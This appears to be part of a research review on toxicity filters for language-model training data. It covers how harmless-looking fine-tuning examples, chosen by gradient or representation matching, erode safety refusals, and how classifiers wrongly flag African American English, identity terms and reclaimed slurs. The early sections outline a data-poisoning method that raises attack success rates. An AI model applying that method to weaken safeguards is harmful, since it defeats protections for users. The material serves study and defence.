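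Further training made that guard far more sensitive but also more prone to false positives. One version caught 99% of the 105 requests but wrongly flagged 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples to its training reduced those false positives to about 1% but also lowered the catch rate to about 90%. The guard still flagged 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, and the best variant flagged 13% of them.

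### Training data that looks harmless

Even a perfect detector of harmful content would miss examples that damage safeguards without containing any. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples by two methods to find the most damaging ones. Both methods need access to the model's internals, in this case those of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

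The first method, representation matching, uses the list of numbers the model produces to encode an example at the last word of the response. It selects the harmless examples whose encodings point in nearly the same direction as those of known harmful examples.

The second method, gradient matching, looks at what the model would learn. The gradient g(z) shows how the training loss on example z changes as the weights change. One small training step on z, with learning rate η, moves the weights from θ to θ′ and reduces the loss ℓ on another example z′ by roughly

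ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η g(z) · g(z′).

If z is a recipe and z′ is a guide to fraud, a large positive product means that training on the recipe also makes the guide to fraud more probable. He and colleagues averaged the gradients for ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and again for the same requests with safe answers. They then scored each harmless example by

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

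and selected the examples with the highest scores. They normalised the gradients so that short responses wouldn't dominate, and used only the first ten tokens of each response, where a model usually shows whether it is going to refuse.

Without the second term, the 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, which should have been the safest, produced an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 3.8% for the lowest-scoring examples when the term was included.

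Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 13.0% over five runs. The ASR was 71.0% with 100 examples chosen by representation matching and 66.5% with 100 chosen by gradient matching. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected harmless examples led to an ASR at least as high. On Dolly, the ASR rose from 8.2% with random examples to 53.3% with gradient matching. The selected Alpaca examples also weakened the safeguards of models that were not used to select them. For Llama 3 8B, the ASR was 57.0% with the examples from representation matching and 25.9% with random ones.

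Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic problems. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Neither a toxicity classifier nor a moderation model is built to flag a number at the start of a line. He and colleagues suggest that such data teaches the model to begin its replies with something other than a refusal.

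A developer is unlikely to end up with the 100 worst examples in Alpaca by accident, so 71% describes an extreme case. But ordinary data can also produce a high ASR, which was 41.0% with 100 random problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions. A toxicity filter wouldn't change Alpaca much either, because by Markov's inequality at most 1.2% of its pairs can have a Toxic-BERT score of 0.5 or more in either half.

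More recent work offers a reason why harmless data has this effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the internal representations of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. They first identified two directions in these representations, one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates compliant responses from refusals. The two directions were almost at right angles in the model's middle layers, which suggests that recognising harm and deciding whether to comply are largely separate processes.

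After the fine-tuning, the representations of harmful prompts had moved far toward compliance but very little along the direction for harm. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups. On this account, the model still detects harmful requests but has become more likely to answer them. A helpful response on almost any subject could push it slightly that way. Zhang and colleagues also observed that open-ended questions were more likely to cause damage and that the damaging responses tended to be longer.

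### Good advice in the wrong setting

Harmless-looking data can cause harms besides weaker refusal. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on advice that is sensible in one setting and tested whether they repeated it where it is wrong. In one experiment, the training data covered farming and animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, and the test questions were about people, for example at work.

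The experiments used four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 1,000 training examples for each subject. Before fine-tuning, a language model judged 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers to the gender-equality questions to be misaligned, meaning clearly at odds with human values. After fine-tuning, the share was 29.2% to 51.1%. Training on advice about keeping and sharing research data had a similar effect on answers about app users' personal data, where the misaligned share rose from 0.2%–2.4% to 11.9%–31.2%. Training on descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs, had a smaller effect on answers about human safety.

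Bakman and colleagues had already filtered this training data by using the judge to find misaligned examples and removing the few it flagged, generally less than 1%. The judge assessed whether each answer was appropriate, which is a much broader test than a toxicity score, yet the remaining examples still caused the problem.

The team attributes this to the model encoding similarly built questions in similar ways. "Which calves should I keep?" and "Which applicants should I hire?" differ in subject but have much the same form. Fine-tuning shifts the encoding of both, so the behavior learned on one carries over to the other. When the team made the encodings less alike during training, misaligned answers became less common in most of the tests. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared vocabulary is only part of the cause.

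The problem is also easy to overlook because the models did about as well as before on most general tests of alignment. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help with the privacy questions. Adding 50 good examples about privacy brought the rate back to its original level, but a developer would have to know in advance which subject was at risk.

These experiments did not measure the ASR, and a language model wrote most of the data to produce this effect. But the team also found a weaker version of the effect in real data. They picked 391 Dolly examples that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers to questions about fairness between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

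### Reasons to filter anyway

A developer can score a typical fine-tuning dataset for toxicity quickly on modest hardware, because Toxic-BERT is a small model that reads each text once. Methods that measure an example's effect on the model take more compute. Hu and colleagues report that scoring a dataset with their gradient-based method takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning, which adds 25% to the time needed for a job with four passes.

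The filter also needs no access to the model, because a toxicity score depends only on the text. A firm that fine-tunes a model through an online service, without seeing the weights, can still filter its data beforehand and reuse the scores when it switches to another model. Gradient and representation matching require the weights of at least one model, although the findings of He and colleagues suggest that an open model can sometimes be used in place of the one being trained.

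Openly abusive text is often worth removing regardless of its effect on safeguards. The owner of a customer-service assistant, for example, doesn't want it to copy insults from old chat logs, and toxicity filters are built to find such insults. The filter will also remove some harmful examples, since the highest-scoring texts in both CB-Harmful and LAT-Harmful are well above any usual threshold.

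Filtering can also help the model with the task it is being fine-tuned for. One of the five tasks Yang and colleagues tested was recognising toxic messages. Adding 1,500 harmful pairs to the training data lowered the models' average score on this task from 79 to 63 out of 100. With only the 392 pairs that GPT-4o had missed, the score was 75. But Yang and colleagues filtered only the added harmful questions. A toxicity filter run over the whole training set would also have deleted many of the toxic messages the models were supposed to learn from.

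People who want to get harmful data past a filter often can, so these benefits apply mainly to developers cleaning their own data in good faith. For them, a moderation model such as Llama Guard is nearly as convenient as Toxic-BERT. It is larger and slower, but it also needs only the text. Developers mainly worried about openly harmful examples would do better to start with a moderation model.

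## Why toxicity classifiers flag dialect, reclaimed words and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag African American English (AAE), identity mentions and reclaimed slurs for different reasons. The people who labelled the training data often mistook harmless AAE for offensive text. They labelled identity mentions mostly correctly, but the data contained too few harmless examples of them. Whether a reclaimed slur is offensive depends on who is speaking to whom, and the classifier receives only the text.

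### African American English

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) pairs the African American English (AAE) sentences "She at the library studying" and "I ain't bothering nobody" with Standard American English versions that mean the same thing. The first leaves out the verb "is", and the second uses a double negative. Both are regular constructions in AAE, and neither sentence is rude.

Someone who rarely reads African American English (AAE) may mistake it for rudeness. As Ghimire recounts, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of AAE correlated strongly with toxicity labels in several large hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call an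 AAE tweet offensive. The tweets hadn't changed, so at least some of the original labels must have come from annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

Ghimire's own benchmark covers Toxic-BERT, the classifier that Pandey and colleagues used to score their fine-tuning data. It compares 10,000 tweets in AAE with 10,000 in Standard American English. An earlier statistical model had estimated the dialect of each tweet, and Ghimire kept only tweets with an estimated probability above 80%. These are the average scores:

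| Toxic-BERT category | AAE | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity-based hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

The largest ratio, for identity-based hate, matters least for a filter because both averages are close to zero. The general toxicity score matters more, and its high values are concentrated in a minority of tweets. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, so at least half would fall below any usual threshold. The overall average is 0.279, so the higher-scoring half must average about 0.5 or more.

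Many of those tweets probably contain swear words, given the high average for obscenity. The benchmark compares different tweets rather than the same message in two dialects, so it can't separate the effect of grammar from those of swearing, subject matter or real hostility. Ghimire attributes the gap to a shortage of AAE in the training data, which is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

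*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of dialect. It compares six methods on text from YouTube and Twitter and on two collections of spoken interviews, controlling for grammar, vocabulary and meaning. Most methods showed bias, and people who used AAE heavily could get substantially higher toxicity scores than other speakers even when they talked about nearly the same subject. The interviews are especially useful because people answering an interviewer's questions have little reason to be abusive.

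The association is also hard to remove. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, found racial bias in several standard classifiers and in two training methods designed to reduce it.

### Identity mentions

According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw initially found nothing wrong with how Perspective's toxicity model handled identity terms. The model performed well on the test data, and an audit found the human ratings accurate. Users then discovered that harmless comments containing identity terms were getting high toxicity scores. A second audit showed that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly. The model had seen too few harmless comments with these words to learn that the words themselves are neutral.

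A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a classifier knows only that a text contains a certain word, and that a share p of the training texts with that word are toxic. If it gives all of them the score s, its average training loss on them is

−[p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s)],

which is smallest when s = p. The best score for the word is therefore the share of its training texts that are toxic. That share can be very high. In HateXplain, a collection of short social media posts, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for minority groups were labelled as hate speech, according to Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*. A classifier that had learned only this would score every such sentence at 0.85, well above a threshold of 0.7.

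Real classifiers also use the rest of the sentence, but a short sentence has few other words to use. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) gives "I'm gay" as a well-known example of a sentence that classifiers wrongly flag, citing 2018 work by Lucas Dixon and colleagues. Dixon and colleagues also built a test for the problem by inserting different identity terms into fixed templates, which produced 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic.

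Hartmann and colleagues used these templates, along with sentences from HateXplain, to test five commercial services: Perspective and the moderation tools of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They made nearly 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named, and calculated

score(sentence naming the majority group) − score(same sentence naming the minority group).

A negative result means the minority term raised the score. For "gay", the average was −0.24, enough to move a sentence from 0.5 to above a threshold of 0.7. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on all five services. Terms for women and Black people had fairly small effects, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white".

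Toxic-BERT makes the same kind of error. Ghimire gives it the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady", which scores 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raises the score to 0.90. A filter set to 0.7 would delete only the version with "Muslim".

Perspective seems to have improved on this problem. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of each service's false positives and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 27% of Microsoft's sample but 6% of Perspective's. They also cite earlier tests by Röttger and colleagues, in which Perspective sometimes flagged too much text about particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any group. It still had trouble with reclaimed slurs and with counter-speech, replies that challenge hate speech and often repeat its words.

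### Reclaimed slurs

Adding harmless uses of "Muslim" to the training data can teach a classifier to treat the word as neutral. This approach helps less with a reclaimed slur, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hostile from another. A filter for fine-tuning data usually has no information about the author or the audience, so its score depends on the word and the text around it.

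Chance and Chang (2025), in *Re-imagining Virtual Communities*, tested how much Detoxify's scores depend on the spelling of the n-word. They collected 1,695 tweets containing the word, written either in full or with an asterisk for the "i", a common way to get past moderation, and scored each tweet in both spellings. The asterisk lowered the score for identity attacks by an average of 0.307 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.462 for tweets that originally had the word in full and 0.204 for those that originally had the asterisk.

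Overall, scores in one of Detoxify's categories fell by 0.307 points, which the paper's abstract describes as a 30.7% reduction in toxicity scores. Since no score can exceed 1, the relative reduction must be at least 30.7% and is probably much larger. Readers recognise the word in either spelling, so the classifier evidently relies heavily on the exact letters. But nobody labelled the tweets as friendly or hostile, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmless tweets the classifier would flag.

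Chance and Chang also surveyed twelve Black social media users, all in their twenties. Five didn't use the word, but eleven agreed that Black people should be free to use it, and ten thought that outsiders never should. They disagreed about whether the word belongs to African Americans or to the whole African diaspora. The sample is too small to represent a community, but even this group didn't agree on a single rule that a classifier could apply.

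Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement in a more detailed study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed, with 100 posts each for the n-word, the "f-word" (here an anti-gay slur) and the "b-word" (used against women). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged over the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word.

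The annotators said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the community and then that the author was an outsider. For each case, the team compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for identity attacks:

average gap = (1/n) Σ |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective score|.

| Slur | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
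|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher, and its scores matched the judgements much better when the author was an outsider. The b-word showed no such pattern, perhaps because so many people now use it casually. Some of the largest gaps between scores and judgements occurred when a word was used in another sense. For example, Perspective gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once because its author used the British slang term for cigarettes.

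The team chose the posts partly for their very high or very low Detoxify scores, so the size of these gaps may not apply to ordinary posts. But other studies had similar findings. Dorn and colleagues, cited by Chance and colleagues, found that hate-speech models too often flagged slurs LGBTQIA+ people used among themselves, and that models performed poorly even with labels from community members. Hartmann and colleagues report that Dias Oliva and colleagues found Perspective systematically flagged too much text from LGBTQIA+ communities.

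### Real differences and classifier errors

Some flagged text really is offensive, and text associated with one group may contain more abuse than text associated with another. Comments that mention gay people, for example, include comments that attack them. Even a perfect classifier would flag such comments more often than comments about gardening, so a higher flag rate doesn't prove bias. The share of a group's text that a classifier flags is

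flag rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR,

where a is the share of the text that is abusive, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of abusive text that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless text that it flags. The flag rate can rise because the group's text contains more abuse or because the classifier makes more errors. This invented example has 1,000 texts in each row:

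| | Abusive texts | Abusive texts flagged | Harmless texts | Harmless texts flagged | Flag rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 900 | 45 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Group B, if it has more abuse | 200 | 160 | 800 | 40 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Group B, if the classifier makes more errors | 100 | 80 | 900 | 120 | 20.0% | 13.3% |

Group B's flag rate is 20% in both cases, but the classifier treats its harmless text worse only in the second. Proebsting and colleagues therefore counted only harmless text when they tested five moderation services, including Perspective, OpenAI's and a version of Llama Guard. They divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a ratio above 1 means the services wrongly flagged that group's harmless text more often than harmless text overall.

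The services wrongly flagged text about seven of the nine groups more often than other text, with slight variation between services. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven groups included white people and men, so an identity term can evidently raise the score even when it names a majority group. The test left out abusive text, so a higher rate of real abuse can't explain these errors.

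Ghimire assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, so the benchmark can't rule out that explanation. As a rough estimate, if abusive tweets scored 0.9 on average and harmless ones 0.05 in both dialects, 27% of the AAE tweets and 12% of the others would have to be abusive to produce the averages Ghimire measured. Some of the tweets are surely abusive, but that difference seems too large to put down to hostility alone.

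For AAE, even the FPR can hide bias, because it depends on the labels. In the table's last row, the classifier flagged 120 harmless texts. If annotators had wrongly labelled 75 of them as abusive, those 75 flags would count as correct, and the measured FPR would fall from 13.3% to 5.5%, almost the same as for Group A. Sap and colleagues found that annotators do make this kind of mistake. A fair test of dialect bias needs labels from people who know the dialect, or pairs of sentences that say the same thing in the two dialects.

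Labels can also wrongly mark hateful text as not hateful. When Hartmann and colleagues read their sample of supposed false positives, they judged 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all. For the other three services, the figure was 2% or 3%. So the objection is partly right, but mislabelling accounts for only a small share of the errors they examined.

### Moderation services and newer models

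Newer classifiers do better on some of this text, but the results vary widely with the data. Hartmann and colleagues measured these false positive rates in 2024:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
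| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |

Civil Comments contains longer online comments, and the team used only those on which all annotators agreed, so it is a fairly easy test. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which often contains no slurs. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, but it also missed 75% of the hateful ones. All five services did badly on the harmless posts in HateXplain.

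For each group, the team measured how reliably a service scored hateful text above harmless text, with 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for guessing. OpenAI's results on ToxiGen varied little between groups, at 87% for text about Black people, 86% for LGBTQIA+ people and 82% for women. Perspective's results varied more, at 75%, 73% and 90% for the same groups. Google's service had the most extreme errors. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

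Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about these two services. Of the four services they tested, they rated Google's the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair, with the largest gaps for sexual orientation. The studies probably disagree mainly because they measure fairness differently. One of Achara and Chhabra's two measures, demographic parity, compares flag rates between groups regardless of whether the flags are correct. A classifier that flags nearly everything scores very well on it, and Google's service flagged over half of the harmless Civil Comments in the other study. The second measure accounts for how positively or negatively a text portrays the group, but it doesn't isolate harmless text either. OpenAI's gap for sexual orientation may therefore partly reflect correct decisions.

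Achara and Chhabra point out that developers have to use OpenAI's classifier before fine-tuning the company's GPT models, so the classifier's quality matters directly for fine-tuning.

Moderation models cover a wider range of categories, so they can also make more kinds of errors. Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation services flagged harmless text about disability as self-harm, text about gay and straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. The services made fewer errors on text typical of generative AI, such as stories, than on short online posts. This is mildly encouraging for developers because many fine-tuning datasets resemble AI output more than tweets, but it may not apply to chat logs.

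Moderation systems also often disagree with each other. Fasching and Lelkes compared how seven systems rated artificial hateful sentences about many groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The ratings were more consistent for groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than for those defined by education, personal interests and class.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for all of these models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) reused the 300 posts with slurs to test four moderation models and four general-purpose language models, with Perspective for comparison. They counted a post as reclaimed if most of the community's annotators read it that way, assuming the author belonged to the community. About 59% of the posts met this definition.

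WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts and nearly all the hostile ones. A developer who chose it for its high catch rate in the tests by Yang and colleagues could lose a lot of harmless text, although it was built to check requests to chatbots and might behave differently on fine-tuning prompts. Llama Guard 3 also flagged posts with the n-word and the f-word at high rates, even when the words were reclaimed. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which friendly use of a reclaimed slur does not do. OpenAI's moderation model often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but scored many hostile posts with the b-word close to zero for hate.

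General-purpose language models were not reliably better judges. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best of the models, beat that only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The same definitions made Llama 3 less accurate.

Chance and Chang measured agreement between each model and the community's majority with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every model had a negative kappa, and the highest was 0.04.

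Some of this low agreement comes from the labels rather than the models. When annotators judged whether the n-word was reclaimed in a given post, they agreed with one another no more than chance (alpha was −0.025). No classifier could reliably match a majority vote based on such judgments, so the n-word figures are of little use for comparing models. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on these disputed labels, because it flagged practically every post.

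## Which text a filter removes

A group's average toxicity score does not determine how much of its text a filter will delete. The African American English (AAE) tweets in Ghimire's benchmark averaged 0.279, with a median of about 0.05. Those figures are consistent with a filter set to 0.7 deleting anywhere from none of the tweets to 40% of them, and a filter set to 0.1 deleting between 23% and 50%. Estimating the effect on a dataset requires actual removal rates.

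### From removal rates to shares

Suppose a group's text makes up a share s of a dataset, and the filter deletes a share r of that text and a share q of everyone else's. Afterwards the group's share is

s′ = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − q)].

A group's share of the filtered data is the amount of its text that remains divided by all the text that remains. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, 500 are in African American English (AAE). A filter that deletes 20% of the AAE examples and 5% of the others leaves 400 AAE examples out of 9,425, so their share falls from 5% to 4.2%.

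The change in a group's share depends on the ratio of the survival rates, (1 − r)/(1 − q). For a small group, the filter multiplies the share by roughly this ratio, which is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 in the example. If r and q are equal, the share stays the same however much the filter deletes.

Lowering the threshold usually makes the ratio worse. Suppose a lower threshold doubles both removal rates, to 40% and 10%. The filter is still four times as likely to delete an AAE example as any other, but the survival ratio drops to 0.67 and the AAE share to 3.4%. (A real threshold change need not double both rates. The result depends on how much of each group's text scores just below the old threshold.)

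Deleting a whole conversation because of one flagged turn can do more damage still. If the filter flags each turn independently with probability p, it deletes a conversation of k turns with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With four turns, a flag rate of 20% per turn becomes a removal rate of 59%, and 5% becomes 19%.

| Rule | AAE removed | Others removed | AAE left | Total left | AAE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
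| No filter | – | – | 500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| Delete each flagged example | 20% | 5% | 400 | 9,425 | 4.2% |
| The same with a lower threshold | 40% | 10% | 300 | 8,850 | 3.4% |
| Delete four-turn conversations with any flagged turn | 59% | 19% | 205 | 7,943 | 2.6% |

The last row is close to a worst case, because flags in real conversations tend to cluster. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes a million conversations between people and chatbots, and counts a conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's moderation tool flags any of its messages. By that measure, 5% were unsafe. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran the tool on a sample of the same data, and it flagged 3.08% of user turns and 4.12% of chatbot turns. The conversations average about two exchanges, so if flags were independent, around 14% of them would contain at least one. The sample had only 1,000 examples, but the gap between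 5% and 14% is large enough to suggest that most flags fall in a small number of conversations.

### The C4 word list

The best-documented deletions come from filtering with a list of forbidden words. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to pretrain models such as T5. Its makers deleted every page containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", "porn", an anti-gay slur and a form of the n-word.

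Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that had gone through every cleaning step except the word-list filter. They estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

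A later count with the same dialect model gives a similar result. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports 447,032 AAE documents without the word list and 280,604 with it, a fall of 37%. The whole corpus shrank by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, so the AAE share fell by roughly a third, from 0.11% to 0.08%. Because the share was tiny even without the word list, the list accounts for only a small part of the scarcity of AAE in C4. Web pages in AAE are rare, or at least the dialect model rarely recognises them.

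Deleting a page for a single word also removes long pages more often than short ones, much as the whole-conversation rule does with conversations. Based on the published sizes of the two versions, the word list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so a deleted page averaged about 1,400 tokens and a surviving one about 430.

Much of the deleted text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity mentions they tested, those of sexual orientations were the most likely to be deleted. In a small random sample of these deleted pages, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex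 marriage or dating.

These removal rates can't be applied directly to a toxicity filter. A word list deletes a biology lesson that contains the word "sex", while a classifier scores the whole sentence and would probably give the lesson a low toxicity score. Some classifiers also catch abuse written in ordinary vocabulary, which a word list misses.

The dialect labels are also unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to check 1,054 of the texts. The speakers found AAE features in fewer than half, and least often where the dialect model's confidence was highest.

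| Model's estimated probability of AAE | Texts in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or of performers such as Lil Wayne, so the 37% is partly a removal rate for pages about hip-hop. It probably also reflects the removal of text written in AAE, because a separate program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is", found all of them less often after filtering with the word list.

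### Deletions that speakers might welcome

Some of the deleted text was reasonable to delete. The three annotators also rated whether each AAE text was appropriate for a language model to generate and whether it reinforced stereotypes of AAE or its speakers. Inappropriate and stereotyping texts were more common in the version of C4 that was not filtered with the word list, so the list had removed many of them.

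The list also left many objectionable texts in the corpus. Annotators judged 28.9% of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. The list missed many of these because they used altered spellings or asterisks. The percentages are uncertain because the annotators agreed only slightly on what was inappropriate (Cohen's kappa was 0.188) and no more than by chance on what was a stereotype (−0.021).

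The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered corpus were probably not written by native AAE speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating AAE on social media. Rap lyrics account for some of the rest. About 12% of the AAE documents in filtered C4, and nearly 15% when the word list was not applied, shared a run of eight tokens with published lyrics. Losing an advertisement in imitation slang does not harm AAE speakers, so the 37% figure overstates how much valuable text the word list removed.

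### Filters that use classifiers

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters that developers have used, or considered using, on pretraining data. They drew equal numbers of AAE and mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2, a collection of web pages, and put the filters' scores on a common scale, where a higher score means the filter is more likely to keep the text. Thirteen of the filters gave AAE texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

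Only one of the 16 is a toxicity classifier. It is a FastText model (a small, fast text classifier) trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, and Dolma's developers used it to clean their corpus. It was among the 13. The other 15 check that a text is in English or rate its quality, so the 13-of-16 result is evidence more about data cleaning in general than about toxicity scores.

The result also shows the direction of the difference but not how much text a filter would remove, because the team compared average scores without setting thresholds or counting deletions. The AAE texts were about a third shorter, which could have affected some scores. The team used only texts to which the dialect model gave an AAE probability of at least 0.8. In C4, annotators found AAE features in less than a third of the texts in that range.

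A second test avoided that last problem by using three known sources of AAE: recorded conversations, tweets and rap lyrics. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and twelve were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Filters may therefore remove a smaller share of everyday AAE than the results for web pages suggest.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, did count deletions, for seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found the sentences that named a person with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They used the database to sort these people by sex and origin. The "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. These are five of the seven filters:

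| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

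Perspective removed almost nothing, and at nearly the same rate for all four groups. The FastText classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of men, but their share of the mentions fell only slightly, from 17.33% to about 17.25% by the share formula. The quality classifier, which keeps pages that resemble a chosen set of good ones, deleted far more text than any toxicity filter and removed more mentions of men than of women.

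This is the best evidence that a toxicity filter with a high threshold can be nearly harmless to representation. But the study covers named people, most of them public figures, and sentences about politicians are a poor proxy for sentences that contain "gay" or are written in AAE.

### How a small loss can be concentrated

A group's removal rate is an average over the kinds of text within the group. If subgroup i makes up a share w_i of the group's text and loses a share r_i of it, then

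r = Σ w_i r_i.

A filter can delete most of what a dataset contains about a subgroup while removing little text overall. Suppose 1% of the mentions of women concern one subgroup, and a filter removes 60% of those but only 0.3% of the rest. It then removes 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.3%, or about 0.9%, of all mentions of women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found signs of this pattern when they looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers had removed. For men, the most common occupations among the removed mentions were similar to those in the full data. For Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" rose into the top five. They note that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but these differences show that the loss was very uneven.

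The subgroup that loses the most text depends on the classifier. On the same samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the FastText model 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged almost every sentence that Perspective did, but only 35.8% of those that the FastText model did. Two developers using different classifiers could therefore have equally low removal rates but delete largely different text.

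Filters may also remove sentences that mention transgender people more often than those that mention cisgender people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters over Common Crawl and collected the 72,659 sentences that at least one of them flagged. Of those sentences, the C4 word list had flagged 76.8% of the ones mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of the ones mentioning cisgender people. The rates for the moderation model Llama Guard 3 were 38.1% and 21.5%. Hatebase, a list of slurs, had a small difference in the opposite direction, at 3.5% and 5.7%.

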